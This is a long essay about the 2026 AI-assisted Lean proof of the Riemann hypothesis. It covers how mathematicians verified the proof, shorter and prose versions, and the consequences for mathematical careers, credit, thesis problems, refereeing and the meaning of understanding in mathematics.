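Mathematicians normally take months to check a major proof, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, pointed out. This time they had a procedure ready. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard had published four tests for AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, and only a person can judge that. For the Riemann hypothesis there is very little to read, because Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, already contained the statement:

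```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Zeta is also zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, but those zeros are well understood and Riemann was not asking about them. Without the clause that excludes them, the statement would be false, so it could not be proved. An extra condition would be more dangerous, as in the earlier example about prime numbers. A version restricted to numbers with a real part above 1 would be true but worthless, since zeta has no zeros there.

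The release also proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, whose statements needed a fresh reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause and shows what would go wrong without each clause. One of these functions is zeta multiplied by 1 − 3^(−s), which adds a zero at about 5.72i, on the edge of the strip where the real part is 0. A statement about zeros inside the strip therefore has to exclude that edge.

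Another result makes it even less likely that the original hypothesis was misstated. Maier reported that volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which concerns only the divisors of whole numbers. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than e^γ × n × ln ln n. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so a reader can check what the result means without reading the definition of the zeta function.

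Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard's examples include a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, which needed over 10,000 lines of definitions. He also found that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily think so.

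The second test is whether the code compiles, which takes unusual hardware for huge archives. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's last theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the archive for the Riemann proof and got identical results. The third test was whether the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and two separate programs then confirmed that it was.

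The fourth test is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's core program. Lean's developers had reported such a bug in the summer, so volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. Huxiu noted that Claude had written con-leche, so it would be unwise to rely on it alone, but a false proof would have had to get past all the other checkers too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded another full set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which confirmed that the five theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

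On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. About three hours earlier, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had argued that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. Maier reported that a few of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, but by then several independent programs had accepted the whole proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran many of the checks, put the chance of anything being wrong at "approximately zero".

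Torres also describes a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the same day, 20 November. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. People could read Masullo's draft but had reason to doubt it, whereas nobody had read the 17 million lines of Lean, although the proof was certain.

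### A theorem without a reason

The Association for Human Mathematics had a stronger case in its other complaint, that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard told The Register, as McBurnett reports. Almost everyone had expected the hypothesis to be true, so mathematicians wanted a proof mainly to learn why. Pagel calls this the extraction problem. The code almost certainly contains new links between areas of mathematics, but nobody knows what they are or where to look.

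Length alone doesn't explain this. The largest comparable archive, from Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, has 43.1 million lines, more than twice as many as the Riemann proof. It follows a proof that about a hundred mathematicians wrote over several decades, so anyone who wonders why a step is there can look it up in the original papers. The project found an issue in one of the published arguments and had to take another route. With the Riemann proof, the Lean code came first and there were no papers to look up.

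Mathematicians can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and that those needing only the versions in Alpöge's release immediately became unconditional. This was a large gain for the discipline, even if the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede are right to argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof must give people understanding.

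The missing reason matters when somebody wants to extend the result. The decimal for 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats after six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Emil Artin's conjecture from the 1920s implies that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that they do if a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. Alpöge's release doesn't cover those functions. Mathematicians can apply his theorem knowing only its statement, but to extend it to Hooley's functions they need to know something about how the proof works. Claude might be able to do that too, and Alpöge expects the method to extend.

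### Two hundred times shorter in five days

On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems, again written with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein's group checked the compact edition, and six different checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. At 50 lines a page, the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages and the readable one about 6,000.

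Other people have tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Rubinstein finished a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, writing with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide reduces the crucial upper limit to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, and it takes some inputs from the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation based on Sernau's proof and Rubinstein's guide, but it also fails to derive the arithmetic bound on which the proof depends.

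| Version | Date | Length | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, Lean | 20 November | 17 million lines | yes |
| Rubinstein, prose | 22 November | 265 pages | no |
| Sernau and colleagues, Lean, readable edition | 25 November | 300,000 lines | yes |
| Sernau and colleagues, Lean, compact edition | 25 November | 76,000 lines | yes |
| Holtz, prose | 2 December | a short paper | no |

So the complete versions are all in Lean, and every version a number theorist could read in a week leaves out the hard part. Mathematicians are interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

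Torres reports that on the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. He may still be right, but progress in the first five days was faster than his forecast suggested. Saunders's article was already out by then, so he was writing about a 17-million-line proof when there was no sign of a shorter version.

The speed is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining machines' proofs will become the mathematician's job. Claude helped write the original proof, the shorter one and Rubinstein's guide. People chose what to simplify and for whom, but they did little of this work without AI. If models improve at exposition as quickly as they have at proof, people could be needed to explain these results for only a short time.

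### Two results that people could follow

Some of AI's other large results have been much easier to understand. In work released on 26 October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts, and the best earlier methods took about 1.31^n steps. If the hypothesis were true, there would be a limit to further improvement, because every method would need at least c^n steps for some fixed c above 1.

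The new algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so for every c above 1, even 1.001, it takes fewer than c^n steps once n is large enough. It may still take more steps than any fixed power of n, so whether P equals NP remains open. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for it on 16 October with no human input.

Lance Fortnow reported on his blog that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This may be partly because the result is an algorithm, so a specialist can run it by hand on a small puzzle, see what each step does, and look for steps to remove. The upper limit in the Riemann proof has no similar small case that a person could work through in an afternoon.

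The refutation also undermined many earlier proofs that a problem was hard, because those proofs had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Riemann proof instead confirmed the theorems that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Complexity theorists could understand the refutation, but they lost more of their earlier work in October than number theorists did in November.

The second example came on 2 December, when Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator turns vectors into other vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves its members outside it. A quarter turn of the plane moves every line through the origin to a different one, so it leaves no line invariant. But with complex numbers, it sends the vector (1, i) to −i times itself, so the multiples of that vector form an invariant subspace.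 Every operator on a complex space of finite dimension two or more has such a subspace.

In infinite dimensions, an operator may have no such vector. For example, the shift, which sends (a, b, c, …) to (0, a, b, c, …), has none, but the sequences that begin with zero still form an invariant subspace. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on a complex Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. According to the Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checks.

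Per Enflo had found a similar counterexample in a wider class of spaces, and his 1987 paper was about 100 pages long. A machine has now answered the harder and more natural version of the question in five pages. So AI's proofs are not always long, and some are shorter than human proofs on easier problems. The Riemann proof may be long because the problem requires it, or because Alpöge and Claude took the first route that worked. Sernau's version suggests that the second reason explains much of the length.

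### Why the Clay Institute has not paid

The Riemann hypothesis carries one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prizes. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, the institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but said that the proof also needs rigorous human understanding, as Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026) reported. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules.

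The Millennium Prize rules predate the current generation of AI. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent outlet, that at least two years must then pass, and that mathematicians around the world must broadly accept it. The institute appoints a committee to examine the solution only after these conditions are met. Alpöge has published code and a four-page note, so the two years have probably not begun. If so, the earliest possible date for an award is December 2028, and only if a suitable paper appears almost at once.

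The one prize awarded so far also took a long time. Grigori Perelman began posting his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute offered him the money in 2010, but he refused it. His papers were terse, and other mathematicians spent years filling in the details and publishing full accounts. The Riemann proof may also end up being explained by people other than its discoverer. But Perelman understood his argument and could answer questions about it, while Alpöge has said he doesn't yet understand large parts of his.

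A committee would also have to decide whom to credit. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, pointed in September to a rule that lets the institute include people in an award if a solution depends crucially on their earlier insights. The user was writing about Navier–Stokes, and imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa because the institute can't give it to an AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, the institute would have to weigh Alpöge's choice of direction against Claude's chain of theta lifts, and decide how much both owed to Stepanov, whose method is more than fifty years old.

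## What research mathematicians stand to lose

Hardly any mathematicians had a realistic chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, so the argument over its prize affects few careers. Most research mathematicians work on smaller questions, like the 372 in OpenAI's October release. Saunders's evidence that AI threatens their profession is the reaction of one man, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist at the University of Geneva and IHES, a research institute near Paris. Gastineau (2026) reports in *Maths et IA* that Duminil-Copin told France Inter radio the day after the release that he had cried so much he woke his daughter. "They annihilated my field of research," he said.

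### A field built on predictions

Duminil-Copin uses probability to study phase transitions, which are abrupt changes such as a magnet losing its magnetism when it gets hot enough. The simplest model of one is percolation, in which each edge of an infinite square grid remains with probability p, independently of the others. If p is at most 1/2, the remaining edges form only finite clusters, but above 1/2 one cluster is infinite. A three-dimensional grid has a threshold too, at about 0.249. Simulations leave physicists in little doubt that all the clusters are finite at that threshold as well, but nobody had proved it when Duminil-Copin received his medal.

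One of Duminil-Copin's theorems concerns walks on a honeycomb that never visit the same point twice. The first step can go three ways and each of the next four can go two ways, so there are 3 × 2⁴ = 48 walks of five steps. Doubling again for a sixth step gives 96, but 6 of those walks go round a hexagon and back to the start, which leaves 90. In 1982 the physicist Bernard Nienhuis predicted that in the long run each extra step multiplies the number of walks by √(2 + √2), or about 1.85. Duminil-Copin and Stanislav Smirnov proved this in 2010.

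Physicists had known the answer for 28 years by then, which is not unusual in this field, where they predict a number or a behaviour and mathematicians look for a proof. The field therefore has many precise, unproved statements that are almost certainly true, and these suit a model that receives one problem in one prompt. Research is probably less exposed to AI when the hard part is finding the right statement.

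The sentence from Duminil-Copin that Saunders relies on gives no examples, so readers can't check it against a list of problems in percolation. Duminil-Copin may have meant that OpenAI's model had settled the questions he was working on, or that he no longer saw any point in working on the rest. The second could be true even if most of the field's problems are still open. Either way, he was talking about his own field, while Saunders suggests that the same thing could "dismantle" mathematics.

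Duminil-Copin objected partly to OpenAI's conduct. Two days after the release, he gave a seminar talk listed in AgoraVox's *Intelligence artificielle et Mathématiques* (2026) under a title that translates as "A serious AI alignment failure in mathematics, 28 days later". Alignment normally means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, but he was probably applying the word to the companies. In a September statement, he and other Fields medallists had called the companies' aims deeply different from mathematicians'. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research Field* (2026) reported that he criticised the mass release and warned that it could discourage young scholars.

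A company could change how it publishes, for instance by giving specialists time to absorb one batch of results before posting the next. That would address the complaint about the company's behaviour, but it would do little to help a young probabilist who expects the next model to solve whatever problem she starts on.

### Professors and students have different things to lose

Cédric Villani, another French Fields medallist, signed the same September statement but reacted differently to the October papers. He called them a historic turning point on France Inter that week and was impressed by what the model could do, according to 20 Minutes' *Le Français Cédric Villani salue une révolution de l’IA en mathématiques* (2026). Villani is a former member of parliament, so he may need open problems to work on less than Duminil-Copin does.

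Gastineau attributes some of the mathematicians' distress to wounded pride. He borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean shame" for what people feel when their own inventions outdo them. He thinks the mathematicians also fear that the mathematics they fell in love with as children will never be the same.

Neither man is likely to lose his job. Most senior mathematicians have permanent posts, but AI takes away a reason to do the work. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, as writing that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". According to Coda Story, Gowers expects people to find it very hard to compete with AI at solving problems even if the models stop improving. Losing that reason to work is a real loss, but it would not by itself reduce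 the number of mathematicians. The profession shrinks if people without permanent posts can't get them or stop wanting them, and a Fields medallist's reaction is weak evidence of whether that will happen.

Some of those people were in a classroom at the University of California, Berkeley, on 10 September, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Ken Ono, a number theorist who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, was speaking to about 150 students, postdocs and professors. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," he said, or into one very different from what they had expected. According to Quanta Magazine, the audience was angry and frustrated, and he couldn't finish a slide without more questions.

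Ono may be right, but he was making a prediction, and he works for a company that benefits if people believe him. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story how the companies pitch AI: if it has solved mathematics, the hardest thing people do, it can solve everything. This pitch works better the more hopeless mathematicians sound. The Irish Times' *The end of maths as we know it?* (2026) says technology firms boast of a future in which people play no part in solving mathematical problems.

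Mathematicians' anxiety about AI is well documented. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reported that about 300 people filled a Royal Society meeting on mathematics and AI in London on 29 October, some of them standing, and another 700 joined online. Ben Green of Oxford, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying that there was potential for a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* Evidence of damage to careers will take longer to appear. American universities fill most research posts over the winter and take most doctoral applications in December and January, so the first figures that could show an effect of the October release will come in 2027.

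### Thesis problems that take an afternoon

A doctoral student needs a problem that is still open, that other mathematicians care about, and that a beginner can solve in three or four years. Such a problem can usually be solved by patiently combining known techniques, and AI is best at this kind of problem. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten short research problems in First Proof's October test, for about $5 each.

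In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society signed a letter saying that, in three months over the summer, the leading models had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, tested AI models on open problems from his own area, algebraic combinatorics. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) explains that lists of open problems give graduate students and postdocs something to aim at. His area has a good running list on a blog that Sam Hopkins maintains, and the University of Minnesota held a conference on the area's open problems in 2022. Anderson asked Claude which three problems on the list looked most suitable for a model working alone, then gave them to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

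He described his own input as "completely devoid of mathematical content". He pointed the models to a folder containing the problem, asked for a solution or a counterexample, and kept telling them to carry on. They struggled with the first problem, though they reported some progress. They produced solutions to the other two, which had been on the blog since September 2019, in a couple of hours each. One of these two problems is about counting matrices over finite number systems. For example, in the smallest system, where 1 + 1 = 0, 6 of the 16 two-by-two matrices have an inverse.

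Anderson put "solved" in quotation marks because he hadn't checked the arguments carefully or run them through Lean. Two out of three is also weak evidence about the rest of the list, since Claude had picked the problems it thought most promising. But that is little comfort to a supervisor, because she would also pick the most promising problems for a beginner, and anyone with a subscription can now do the same and have a draft by the evening.

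Universities award doctorates for original results, so if a model solves a student's problem in her third year, she may have to start again to get the degree. She has still had the training, which is arguably the main purpose of a thesis. Students can learn a great deal from proving something that a machine has already proved, just as chess players still study positions that computers have worked out completely. Universities could change the originality rule fairly easily, for example by accepting an independent proof or a much clearer explanation of a machine's proof. Persuading a hiring committee that such a thesis is as good as a new theorem would be harder.

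Students can also use the models to attempt harder problems than beginners could manage before. This helps those who learn to judge the models' output. But students who can't yet tell a good argument from a merely plausible one will probably have to work through some problems without help first, and those problems are now disappearing.

### Credit for theorems

The system of credit makes the damage worse, because it mostly rewards people for proving things first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis gives an example from before AI was any good at proving theorems. He recalls that his brightest mathematical idea never appeared in a journal and exists only as a preprint, which other papers have cited dozens of times. He thinks its real innovation was two definitions, and that the theorem they made possible mattered less. The language he introduced eventually appeared in a 700-page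 book.

Bessis isn't bitter about this, and he has enjoyed seeing people use his idea, but a postdoc applying for jobs would have needed the publication. This distortion did limited harm for most of the last century, because proving hard theorems was at least good evidence that somebody understood the subject. A list of theorems is poor evidence of understanding once a person can obtain a theorem by typing "keep going".

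*« Les mathématiques sont infinies »* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, in a talk at Harvard in mid-November, asked mathematicians to move to "maths 2.0" and stop judging one another by the number of problems they solve. Part of the idea is to judge them at the blackboard, where they have to explain an argument and answer questions about it.

This would be a better test of understanding than a publication list, but a much slower one. A research post at a good department can attract several hundred applicants. Interviewing 400 of them for an hour each would take one person ten working weeks, so a committee would still need a quick way to cut 400 names to a shortlist of ten. Committees now use papers and letters of recommendation. Letters may come to count for more, which would favour students whose supervisors are well known.

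Teaching is one of two kinds of mathematicians' work that already look fairly safe. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have to take mathematics courses, and universities employ many mathematicians largely to teach them. Students would still need these courses if every open conjecture were settled, though AI may affect teaching in other ways. Mathematicians could still lose the research time that usually comes with a teaching post if their university decides it no longer needs to pay for theorems.

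The other is judging and explaining results. In *De la démonstration à la vérification, comment l'IA redéfinit la recherche mathématique* (Atlantico, 2026), Thierry Berthier, who teaches at the University of Limoges, and Charaf Louhmadi, an engineer, reply directly to Duminil-Copin. They argue that the value of a researcher's work is moving towards choosing questions, checking answers and understanding them, provided that institutions adapt. They say that AI ends the scarcity of proofs and that the mathematician remains. This is true but incomplete, because the job market was built on that scarcity. The Riemann proof is another reason for caution, because Claude also did much of the shortening and explaining.

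### More papers than referees

Journals depend on unpaid specialists to check submissions, and a careful report on a long proof can take weeks. At one working week per paper, the 722 papers from October would take one referee about 15 years. Journals don't have to referee a GitHub repository, but anyone can submit papers like the two that came out of Anderson's experiment.

Many editors first ask a specialist for a quick opinion on whether a paper deserves a full review. Anderson wrote that, in the old days, he might well have said yes to both of his own papers, and he may have been right to, since the results could be correct and interesting. But the system relied on papers being hard to write. An author who has spent a year on a proof will usually have checked it before asking someone else to spend a month on it. Anderson, by contrast, had put about as much thought into his papers as into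 setting up the web pages that host them.

Lean can take over part of the referee's job. If a journal required a formal proof of every AI-written result, a referee would only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed one and decide whether the result matters. The second question has always been harder to agree on. People would still have to reject the many correct but dull papers, and rejecting a correct theorem takes more explaining than rejecting a wrong one.

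So far, the flood of submissions is more expected than measured. People reported solving 2,600 problems over the Thanksgiving weekend, so the supply exists, but it is unclear how many of the solutions will be submitted to journals. A student who solved forty minor conjectures in four days may not bother to write any of them up.

### Reasons to hide a good question

Anderson's title evidently refers to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilisations stay silent because any that reveals its position risks destruction by another. The summary of his post reads, "An open problem list is a bullseye painted on your field." Anyone who publishes a good question now gives thousands of people a problem to try solving with a model.

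Someone who just wants the answer to a question should publish it at once, because a stranger may solve it for nothing. Mathematicians have a reason to hide a question only if they hoped to solve it themselves or were saving it for a student. These are often the best questions a researcher has. They come from knowing an area well enough to see what should be true and roughly how to prove it, and younger mathematicians learn what the area is about by discussing them.

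Secrecy is an old response to this kind of incentive. Early in the sixteenth century, Scipione del Ferro discovered how to solve cubic equations and told almost nobody, because mathematicians of his day defended their positions in public contests and a method unknown to rivals gave him an advantage. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years before most of his colleagues knew. Mathematicians publish freely when it benefits them more than secrecy, and AI has changed that calculation for unsolved problems, though not for finished proofs.

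The Navier–Stokes affair is the best evidence that the danger is real. OpenAI began its run after hearing rumours of other people's success and finished within days. But that is one case, about one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and no company is likely to send 10,000 agents after a rumour in algebraic combinatorics. Anderson argues that nobody needs to, because a single subscription is enough. It is hard to find out how many mathematicians have become more secretive, since people who hide their questions don't announce it. Fewer new entries on public problem lists would hint at it, but people might also stop posting because a chatbot had already answered their questions.

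Anderson published the prompts, the transcripts and the models' papers, partly to convince colleagues who still doubted what the models could do.

### How quickly the good problems are going

Several of these harms depend on the supply of problems that are both interesting and within a person's reach. Tao was worried about this supply before the Navier–Stokes result. *Pour le salut de la discipline* (Lausson, 2026) reports that in early September he proposed declaring some categories of problems off limits to AI, to avoid destroying what he called the ecosystem in which future mathematicians develop.

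The Erdős problems give a rough idea of the speed. Thomas Bloom picked out 68 hard ones in August, and 17 of them had been solved by 29 October. If a quarter of the remaining problems were solved every two months, about 12 would be left a year after he picked them. The pace will probably not be steady, since the easier problems tend to be solved first and a new model can suddenly speed things up.

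Open problems are slow to replace. Erdős posed them for about 65 years, more prolifically than anyone else of his time. In August, 652 of his problems were still open, so he posed about ten a year that were good enough to record and hard enough to stay unsolved. Thousands of other mathematicians also pose problems, so the total supply is far larger, but the models also attempt far more problems than his.

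The headline of Lausson's report on Tao's Harvard talk includes the quotation "Mathematics is infinite," and in one sense no machine can use it up. The refutation of the unit distance conjecture led to that of the sum-product conjecture, and both left new questions. Anyone can also produce unlimited questions by changing a number in an old one. But questions that people want answered are scarce, and it usually takes time for people to want an answer. Mathematicians cared about the Jacobian conjecture partly because so many good people had failed to prove it. If a model settles a conjecture the same afternoon somebody states it, there is no time for the conjecture to become famous.

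Tao's proposal would protect some of that time, but it seems hard to enforce. An agreement among universities and the big companies would not cover individuals with AI subscriptions, and any one of them could settle a reserved problem. A weaker version might work, in which journals and prize committees agree to give no credit for AI solutions to reserved problems. This would remove most of the reason to use AI on them. A student could then still earn credit for her own proof after an AI had found one, but she would have to avoid reading the AI's proof, and others would have to trust that she had not read it.

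### Leaving for the companies

Some mathematicians have already moved to AI companies. Ono went to Axiom Math, and Alpöge works at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are attractive because they have models that nobody outside can use and far more computing power than any department, and they don't require anyone to spend years in temporary posts. But a few prominent cases are not enough to tell how many people are leaving, or whether they would otherwise have stayed in academia.

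One physicist who left academia turned out to be useful to those who stayed. According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), a talented former graduate student of the physicist Andrew Strominger paused a promising academic career to join OpenAI. Strominger told him that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did. Strominger had been unimpressed by ChatGPT, but he was curious enough to try a more powerful version with colleagues, and they made what Harvard calls a significant discovery.

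Alpöge and Buckmaster likewise achieved more with AI than either could have expected to without it. Established researchers like them are best placed to gain, because they already know which questions matter and can tell when a model's output is nonsense. The position of people who refuse to use the tools is less clear. A panel of mathematicians from MIT, Harvard, Northwestern and New York University discussed how opportunities are changing both for those who embrace AI and for these "AI vegans", according to *Au lendemain de la « mathocalypse », les mathématiciens explorent les implications de l'IA*. A tenured professor can safely refuse to use AI, but a second-year student whose competitors for a job all use Claude probably can't, whatever she thinks of the company that makes it.

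## Whether mathematics is theorems or understanding

Mathematics could survive the loss of most of its jobs. People did mathematics for thousands of years before anyone paid them to do research, and theorems stay true even if mathematics departments close. The harm to careers therefore doesn't settle Saunders's bolder claim that AI could "dismantle" mathematics itself. That depends on whether mathematics is supposed to produce theorems or people who understand something. 2026 was an excellent year for theorems, but its effect on understanding is much harder to judge.

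### Thurston's answer

Many mathematicians who write about AI now quote William Thurston, an American geometer who received a Fields Medal in 1982. In a 1994 essay, he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He wrote that measuring progress in theorems was a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes this comparison at length. The printout would be correct, but nobody would learn much from it. By contrast, Euclid's proof that the primes never run out takes only a few lines. If you multiply any list of primes together and add 1, the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list.

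In 2010 an undergraduate asked on the website MathOverflow what someone who was not a Gauss or Euler could contribute to mathematics. Thurston replied that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Even Fermat's last theorem mattered to him mainly for the ideas people developed while trying to prove it. Étienne Ghys, permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, took a similar view in *Le Monde* on 22 November. *Mathématiques, passion et engagement* (Lommé, 2026) quotes him as saying that a proof is a way of understanding as well as a certificate of truth. Ghys had to rewrite the column before it appeared because AI was moving so fast.

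When Thurston argued in 1994 that theorems were not the point of mathematics, no machine could compete with him at proving them, so he had no defeat to excuse. People who make the same argument just after a machine has beaten them have an obvious motive, and David Bessis, a former research mathematician, admits that it sounds like a convenient excuse.

### Theorems as a currency

In his April essay, Bessis argues that even if understanding was the product of mathematics, mathematicians rewarded theorems because theorems served as a currency. It is hard to measure how much an idea has improved other people's thinking, but easy to agree on who proved a conjecture first. Mathematicians gave the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems, and gave little credit for definitions or explanations. Bessis calls this their honour code, and quotes the Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy,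 who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds".

The code was roughly fair as long as a hard proof was good evidence of a new idea. Bessis used a definition from his unpublished preprint to prove the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his area, and the proof established his reputation. He thinks the proof was the wrong piece of work to credit, though he was the right person.

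AI breaks this link, because a model can supply a proof without giving anyone a new idea. This explains Bessis's claim, in his subtitle, that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it". He thought AI could destroy the academic system that uses theorems as its currency, and predicted that students would leave and funding would run out. But it would barely touch the work of making sense of mathematics, which the AI companies were hardly attempting. He expected human mathematics to survive in a changed form.

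Bessis also described how damage to the first could spread to the second. Early in 2026 the start-up Math Inc used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on the densest way to pack equal balls in 8 and 24 dimensions, for which she had received a Fields Medal. The Lean proof was about 200,000 lines long. Volunteers from the Mathlib community were already working on the same project, and many were angry. They wanted general definitions and lemmas that other people could reuse, which Alex Kontorovich calls "canonization". Somebody could still do that work, but could no longer get the credit for finishing first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalisation, said that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects.

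This episode supports Saunders better than Duminil-Copin's remark does, because it shows how a correct result can harm the discipline. Math Inc's proof removed the reward for the part of the work that would have helped people understand. But the harm depended on the reward system, and the volunteers would have lost much less if hiring committees valued canonization as much as priority.

Bessis also worried about what he calls the Overhang, the stock of discoveries that someone could make just by connecting ideas already in the literature. He thinks it is gigantic, because a professional mathematician reads only a few hundred of the millions of papers. His own best definition was essentially equivalent to a construction in algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics. A person who makes such a connection usually adds new concepts and problems, which replenish the stock, but Bessis feared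 that AI would only use it up. The unit distance counterexample is some evidence against this. It connected two existing areas and soon led to the refutation of the sum-product conjecture, though nine mathematicians had first rewritten the model's proof so that others could follow it.

### What Bessis changed in November

In April Bessis described a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a nuclear scenario, but he did not expect it to happen exactly that way. While preparing a talk for the École normale supérieure in Paris on 18 November, he reread the passage and realised that he now expected such a proof, possibly as early as 2027 or 2028. He polled his followers on X, and two in five of the 763 who voted thought AI would prove the hypothesis before 2028. Nearly a quarter chose the four years after that. Alpöge announced his proof two days after the talk.

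Bessis kept his theory. In his essay of 23 November, he wrote that something huge was over and would not come back, though he did not think mathematics itself was finished. He called the fall of the theorem economy "both a first-order disaster and a near-miracle". It is a disaster for students who hoped to make a living by proving theorems. The near-miracle is presumably that mathematicians finally have to explain what else their subject is for.

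According to *Bewiesen, nicht verstanden* (2026), a German blog post written with Claude, he also rejected two ways of saving the old arrangement as too defensive to work. One is "vegan math", in which funders pay people to prove theorems without AI. The other is turning mathematics into a competitive sport like chess.

The Riemann proof fits Bessis's April account closely, since mathematicians learned for certain that the hypothesis is true, but not why. His April claim that the models' ability to canonize proofs barely exceeded zero now looks weaker. Two days after his November essay, Sernau's group posted its much shorter version of the Riemann proof, written with Claude. A short proof may still be hard to reuse, but shortening is part of canonizing a proof.

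### Collas's loop

Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, made a related argument in August. Its main steps are:

1. Machines now produce the part of mathematics that people can count, which is theorems, proofs and counterexamples.
2. This part was always the residue of the work. The product is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild from what others left behind.
3. Residue and understanding form a loop. Understanding guides the choice of questions and definitions, investigating them produces theorems, and reading and teaching those theorems renews the understanding.
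4. Machines are strong only on the stretch where investigation produces theorems. If people neglect the rest, results accumulate that nobody can build on.
5. Nobody has ever paid for understanding directly, so whether the rest of the loop continues is a decision for funders and institutions.

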